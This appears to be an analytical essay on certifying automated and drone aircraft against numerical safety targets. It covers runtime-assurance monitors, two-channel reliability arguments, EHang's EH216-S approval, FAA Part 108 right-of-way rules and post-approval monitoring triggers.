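EASA's means of compliance for large or high-risk drones (SAIL V and VI) leaves out machine learning. When commenters asked why, EASA replied that manufacturers may still use machine learning, but that the document "does not provide sufficient guidance" for showing that machine-learned parts meet their safety objectives. Manufacturers can use the document only to show that such a part has no effect on safety. For anything else, EASA advises them to contact the agency early. France's civil aviation authority proposed making this contact compulsory, but EASA kept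 it as advice.

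## How the target shapes design and approval

Nobody can show by testing that a complex function has a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so manufacturers try to design aircraft that do not need it to be that reliable. They can give the function a smaller role, keep a remote pilot to correct it, fly where a crash would hurt few people, or add a simple device that overrides it. Each choice makes the safety claim depend partly on something other than the function, which the applicant then has to justify.

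### Smaller roles, remote pilots and empty land

Emergency automatic landing shows how much a smaller role can help. If the pilot of a light aircraft collapses, a passenger presses a button and the system flies to an airport and lands. Pilatus' PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, won certification for such a system in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that the system then fails to land safely once in 100 attempts:

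10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour.

Without the system, the rate would be about 10⁻⁶. By the zero-failure bound, 300 landings without a failure would support the figure of one in 100. But if the same system landed a pilotless aircraft after every one-hour flight, it could crash once every 100 hours. Approval for emergencies is therefore weak evidence that a system is fit for routine use.

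Keeping a remote pilot also lowers the demands on the automation. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, took this approach when it set out to automate the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, from taxi to landing under supervision from the ground. In June 2023 it announced that the FAA had accepted its certification plan, which relied on existing rules for normal and transport category aircraft, without special conditions or exemptions. Later that year the company flew a Caravan with nobody aboard.

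The radio link limits how much a remote pilot can contribute to meeting the safety target. If the link is down for 1 per cent of flying time, even a perfect pilot can correct at most 99 per cent of the automation's failures. Automation that fails dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour would still cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, and more if one electrical fault could disable both the automation and the link.

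Restricting an aircraft to sparsely populated areas loosens the safety target it must meet. Under SORA's ground-risk model, a drone over land with five people per square kilometre is allowed to lose control a thousand times as often as the same drone over a town with 5,000. The operator then has to show that a failing drone will not reach the town.

### A simple monitor around a complex controller

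Runtime assurance leaves a complex function in control but lets a simpler system overrule it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes three parts: a primary controller that flies the aircraft, a monitor that checks the primary controller's commands and the aircraft's state, and a backup controller that replaces or changes any unsafe command.

The primary controller can be a neural network or a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

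The Boeing 777 uses a version of the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) identifies ASTM's standard F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance.

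Runtime assurance appeals to applicants because they can concentrate the most rigorous work on the monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can change the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. That would help with software that developers update every few months. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

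The monitor has to act while the backup can still save the aircraft, so it needs to check whether the aircraft can still recover. This is a stricter test than checking whether the aircraft has broken a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but which no controller can stop in time.

Suppose that a drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres per second. The backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor takes half a second to react, and the measured position may be five metres off. The backup must take over at a distance of

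20² ÷ (2 × 4) + 20 × 0.5 + 5 = 65 metres.

If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to about 82 metres. A monitor set to switch at 65 metres would then let the drone overshoot the boundary by up to 17 metres. A proof that the monitor always switches at 65 metres would still be correct, because the error is in the assumed braking.

Wider margins prevent late switching but cause more unnecessary takeovers. A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it would intervene wrongly about once every 28 hours. If the backup responds by ending the flight, each false alarm counts as a loss of control under SORA, and the aircraft would exceed the SAIL II limit of one loss of control per 100 hours.

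An Airbus incident from 1997 shows how hard this balance can be. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an A300 that stalled repeatedly. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as specified, reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

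The second incident involved an A340 that lost power from two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. An independent device could detect low fuel in the tanks that fed the engines, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, but it made the independent warning depend on the system it was supposed to check.

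Shared sensors create a similar dependence, because one false position can mislead both the primary controller and its monitor. Giving the monitor its own satellite receiver would not help against jamming, which affects both receivers.

Runtime assurance also suits some functions much better than others. A few lines of arithmetic can check whether a drone is about to leave its permitted area. But checking whether a neural network has missed a helicopter in a camera image requires another way of finding helicopters, which may be as complex as the network. Radar could provide that check, but the designers would have to show how often it misses the same aircraft as the camera. Many of the pilot's duties involve this kind of perception, so a simple monitor cannot cover all of them.

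### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two complex programs, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard and that each program fails in 1 per cent of those. Each then fails once in 10,000 situations overall. Multiplying gives 10⁻⁸ for both failing together, but even if the programs fail independently within the hard situations, the correct figure is

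0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. A system has two channels, and either can make it safe when a dangerous situation, called a demand, arises. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it contains no fault that could cause a critical failure. Their original example was a nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor.

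Let A fail on one demand in 10,000, and let an assessor have a doubt of one in 1,000 that B is perfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the argument assumes the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per demand.

The multiplication is valid because B's perfection is a fixed property of its design. A hard situation makes A more likely to fail but cannot put a fault into B, so the argument holds even if the two channels do not fail independently.

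The result averages over the assessor's uncertainty about B, so it is not an ordinary failure rate. Over a million demands, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the two channels never fail together and a 0.1 per cent chance that they fail together up to about 100 times. Every aircraft of the type carries the same monitor, so a fault in it would affect the whole fleet.

The argument holds only if the evidence for A comes from realistic tests and B is perfect with respect to the right safety property. A claim of 10⁻⁴ for A needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. The monitor on the A300 did not meet the condition for B. If testing or analysis reveals a fault in B, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel. The calculation leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately.

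The condition that matters most concerns causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for *C*, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use. With that value, the 10⁻⁷ figure rises to about 10⁻⁵, and proving B more thoroughly makes almost no difference. Their own example uses less optimistic figures, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, and gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

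The argument needs a further change for aircraft because they cannot simply shut down in flight. A monitor can disconnect a faulty controller, but something else must then fly the aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the controller's failure rate per hour by the probability that the monitor is flawed, then add the rate of failures in shared equipment. If the controller violates a safety limit 10⁻⁴ times per hour and the probability of a flawed monitor is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the backup also fails in one takeover out of 1,000, the total rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 200 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, before counting failures in shared sensors.

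The doubt of 10⁻³ is also hard to check. A direct test would require examining thousands of monitors verified to the same standard and counting how many contained a fault. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities, although they consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

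By the same argument, the benefit for software updates is limited. An update to the primary controller leaves the monitor's proof and its 10⁻³ figure valid, but it may change how often the primary fails, so the primary's 10⁻⁴ figure needs new evidence.

Certification practice follows the same reasoning but doesn't use the probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft development guidelines let designers build a level A system from a level C operating channel and a level A monitor. This could matter for machine learning, because EASA said it would initially accept machine-learned parts only up to level C. It is still difficult to find functions that a simple monitor can check.

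### What each approval route accepts as evidence

An authority can approve an aircraft design, a particular operation or an operator. The evidence that stands for the number differs accordingly:

| Route | What the authority approves | What stands for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Type certification | A design | Failure analysis, development assurance and tests, which the authority reviews |
| SORA authorisation | A particular operation | Evidence that the operator meets the objectives for its grade, from declarations at low grades to failure calculations at the highest |
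| Part 108, as the FAA proposed it | Operators, for many flights of a similar kind | The manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA |

Type certification gives the authority the most to examine, but the published requirements need not contain a number. The clearest example is EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless Chinese air taxi with 16 motors and two passenger seats. Its requirements appear in *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper China presented to the assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Hazardous conditions must be extremely remote, and major ones remote.

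Europe and the United States use the same terms, but the Chinese clause attaches no probabilities to them. Jiemian's *China drafts unified eVTOL airworthiness standards, streamlining certification* contrasts this with the European eVTOL rules, which set a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for fatal failures. The Chinese authority may have agreed on numbers with EHang separately, since the company had to submit for approval its methods of showing compliance. Outsiders cannot tell from the safety clause how strict the test was.

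Other clauses limit how far the design may rely on the remote crew. Flight control must not depend on the radio link, and a propulsion failure must not require the crew to act immediately. The aircraft must also detect and avoid hazards. The English text lists terrain, obstacles, bad weather and other unmanned aircraft, but covers crewed aircraft only under a general duty to avoid "potential conflicts".

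China approved the EH216-S design on 12 October 2023, according to the *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023). Macey's *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S* (2023) reports more than 40,000 test flights and 450 compliance test items. By October 2026 the aircraft had made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, according to Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026). If those flights averaged ten minutes and none ended in a fatal accident, they would support a claim that the fatal accident rate is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 180,000 times the European limit for a single failure condition, so the safety case for carrying passengers still depends on the analysis.

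A type certificate has not been enough to start an ordinary taxi service. EHang's joint venture in Hefei obtained an operating certificate in 2025. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports that a year later EHang had completed over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights there but had not yet begun commercial operation. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an "indefinite regulatory stall" in China.

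SORA starts from explicit numbers but often does not require a calculation. Aniculaesei (2026) argues in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that such rules state how safe an operation should be, but not how developers should build and verify the software. An operator can therefore satisfy the authority without clearly tracing the safety objective through to the code. This criticism applies mainly to the lower and middle SAILs, because EASA's guidance for SAIL V and VI sets failure limits and requires development assurance.

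Part 108 would make approval in the United States less dependent on individual cases. Most commercial drones now need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposes to let approved operators make many such flights under common rules, using drones whose manufacturers declare that they comply with accepted standards. The agency would not have to examine every design, but the standards would then contain many of the assumptions that an applicant would otherwise have to defend. A manufacturer could comply fully with a standard that assumed too little air traffic.

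The FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule by 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which examines federal rules, had been reviewing it since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December, 16 months after the FAA published its proposal.

### Who has to avoid whom

The main dispute over Part 108 concerns crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that the proposal would generally give drones the right of way over these aircraft. Crewed aircraft would keep priority if they broadcast their position, took off or landed at an airport or heliport, or flew in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas.

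Drones would need to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over those densest areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting would have to give way to a drone that may be too small to see in time. More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation for two weeks.

Many commenters wanted more crewed aircraft to carry a broadcasting device, preferably a cheap portable one. Some said that requiring one at low altitude was the only workable protection. Others objected to making existing pilots pay to accommodate drones and wanted the drones to carry better sensors. Drone companies replied that such sensors are expensive and unproven. The FAA had considered requiring broadcasting equipment below 500 feet but left the requirement out because of its cost and burden.

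A calculation with SORA's target, which does not apply in the United States, shows what is at stake. The gas model example earlier gave 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour without avoidance. Suppose that 20 per cent of these would involve aircraft that do not broadcast, that their pilots never see the drone, and that the drone avoids nine in ten of the other collisions. The remaining fraction is

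0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28,

which leaves about 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour, ten times SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace. Even if the drone avoided every aircraft that broadcast, it would meet the target only if silent aircraft accounted for less than 3 per cent of the potential collisions. Giving the drone priority changes who is legally at fault, but it reduces the collision rate only if the other pilot can see the drone.

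*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to using population density to decide which drones need sensors. Density determines how many people a falling drone may hit, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. Crop-spraying aircraft, for instance, work at low altitude over nearly empty land. CSIS would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position wherever there is a meaningful chance of meeting them, and would also encourage more crewed aircraft to broadcast. The chance of an encounter is a better basis for a rule than population density, although the FAA would need traffic data for places where many aircraft leave no electronic record.

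### Whether numbers discipline design

Aviation adopted numerical targets because systems on large aircraft were becoming so complex in the 1960s that they warranted more objective standards, according to John Vincent, the head of the International Federation of Airworthiness, cited in The Air Current. To meet a numerical target, engineers have to list what can fail and compare designs on the same scale. In the earlier example of two flight computers, the calculation showed that a shared cooling system mattered far more than a third computer, which an instruction to make the design "very safe" would not have revealed.

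The same arithmetic gives applicants a reason to choose convenient assumptions. Reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major relaxes its limit ten thousandfold, which few design changes can match. MCAS was held to the looser limit because Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly. Similarly, an engineer can make a mediocre network look excellent by treating 12 similar camera images as independent.

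The 10⁻⁹ target is partly a convention, since accounts of its origin start from different accident rates. The FAA traces it to about one severe accident per million flight hours, whereas Vincent starts from roughly four per million in the 1970s. With the same share attributed to aircraft systems and the same hundred failure conditions, Vincent's figure would lead to a target of 4 × 10⁻⁹.

A numerical target makes design more rigorous when someone can check the inputs to the safety calculation, such as the failure rate of a motor or the interval between tests of a standby computer. If nobody can check an input, such as a pilot's response or the share of failures that affect two channels at once, designers can meet the target by assuming a favourable value. Dropping the target would not remove those assumptions. In the dispute over right of way, a target also replaces an argument about who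 should pay with a question that traffic surveys could answer. A sensible authority would therefore keep the target but require evidence for each assumption that strongly affects the result, or a plan to check it in service.

### What monitoring after approval should trigger

Accidents are too rare for operators to check the safety case by counting them. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year and just meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour would average one accident every 10,000 years. The events whose probabilities are multiplied together in the calculation happen much more often, so operators can compare their observed rates with those assumed in the safety case.

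China's conditions for the EH216-S require in-service monitoring of equipment whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, but the clause does not specify which findings should ground the aircraft. CSIS finds that Part 108 offers little guidance on maintenance compared with the rules for crewed aviation, and doubts that the FAA has enough capacity to inspect a rapidly growing number of operators.

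Triggers are most useful if the authority and the manufacturer agree on them before approval, when neither yet has a fleet to protect. For an aircraft with a monitor and backup, they could look like this:

| Assumption | Finding that triggers action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The backup has to take over once in 1,000 hours | 40 or more takeovers in 25,000 hours | Investigate, and limit flights to areas with lower risk |
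| The monitor never misses a violation | One missed violation | Suspend flights that rely on the monitor until engineers replace it |
| No sensor fault misleads both channels | One fault that does | Recalculate the risk without assuming independence |
| Few nearby aircraft fail to broadcast | A traffic survey finds more than the safety case allows | Add sensors or stop flying there |

The first trigger is statistical and is set at 40 takeovers in a quarter. The safety case predicts 25 takeovers in the 25,000 hours the fleet would fly in that time. At the predicted rate, chance would produce 40 or more in well under 1 per cent of quarters, but if the true rate had doubled, takeovers would reach the threshold more than nine times in ten. A lower threshold would detect smaller increases but lead to more needless investigations.

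The second trigger has to respond to a single event because, according to the safety case, that event cannot happen. If the fleet kept flying until the number of misses was statistically significant, it would be relying on an argument that had already failed. Similarly, after one catastrophe from a cause with a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹, the authority should doubt the claim before it blames bad luck. For the fleet above, the claimed rate implies a one in 10,000 chance of such an accident in a year.

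The response to an event must not depend on an assumption that the event called into question. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered operators to give pilots revised instructions for an unwanted nose-down command, and the model stayed in service. These instructions still relied on pilots to recognise and correct the fault in time, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first.

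Reliable recording matters as much as the thresholds. The agencies that monitor vertical separation between airliners struggle with control centres that report no errors month after month. A drone operator that loses permission to fly after reporting a fault likewise has a reason to report fewer faults. Aircraft can record every takeover automatically, but a violation that the monitor misses does not appear in its log. Finding one requires an independent source, such as ground radar or a separate position recorder, and someone other than the operator to compare that source with the log.
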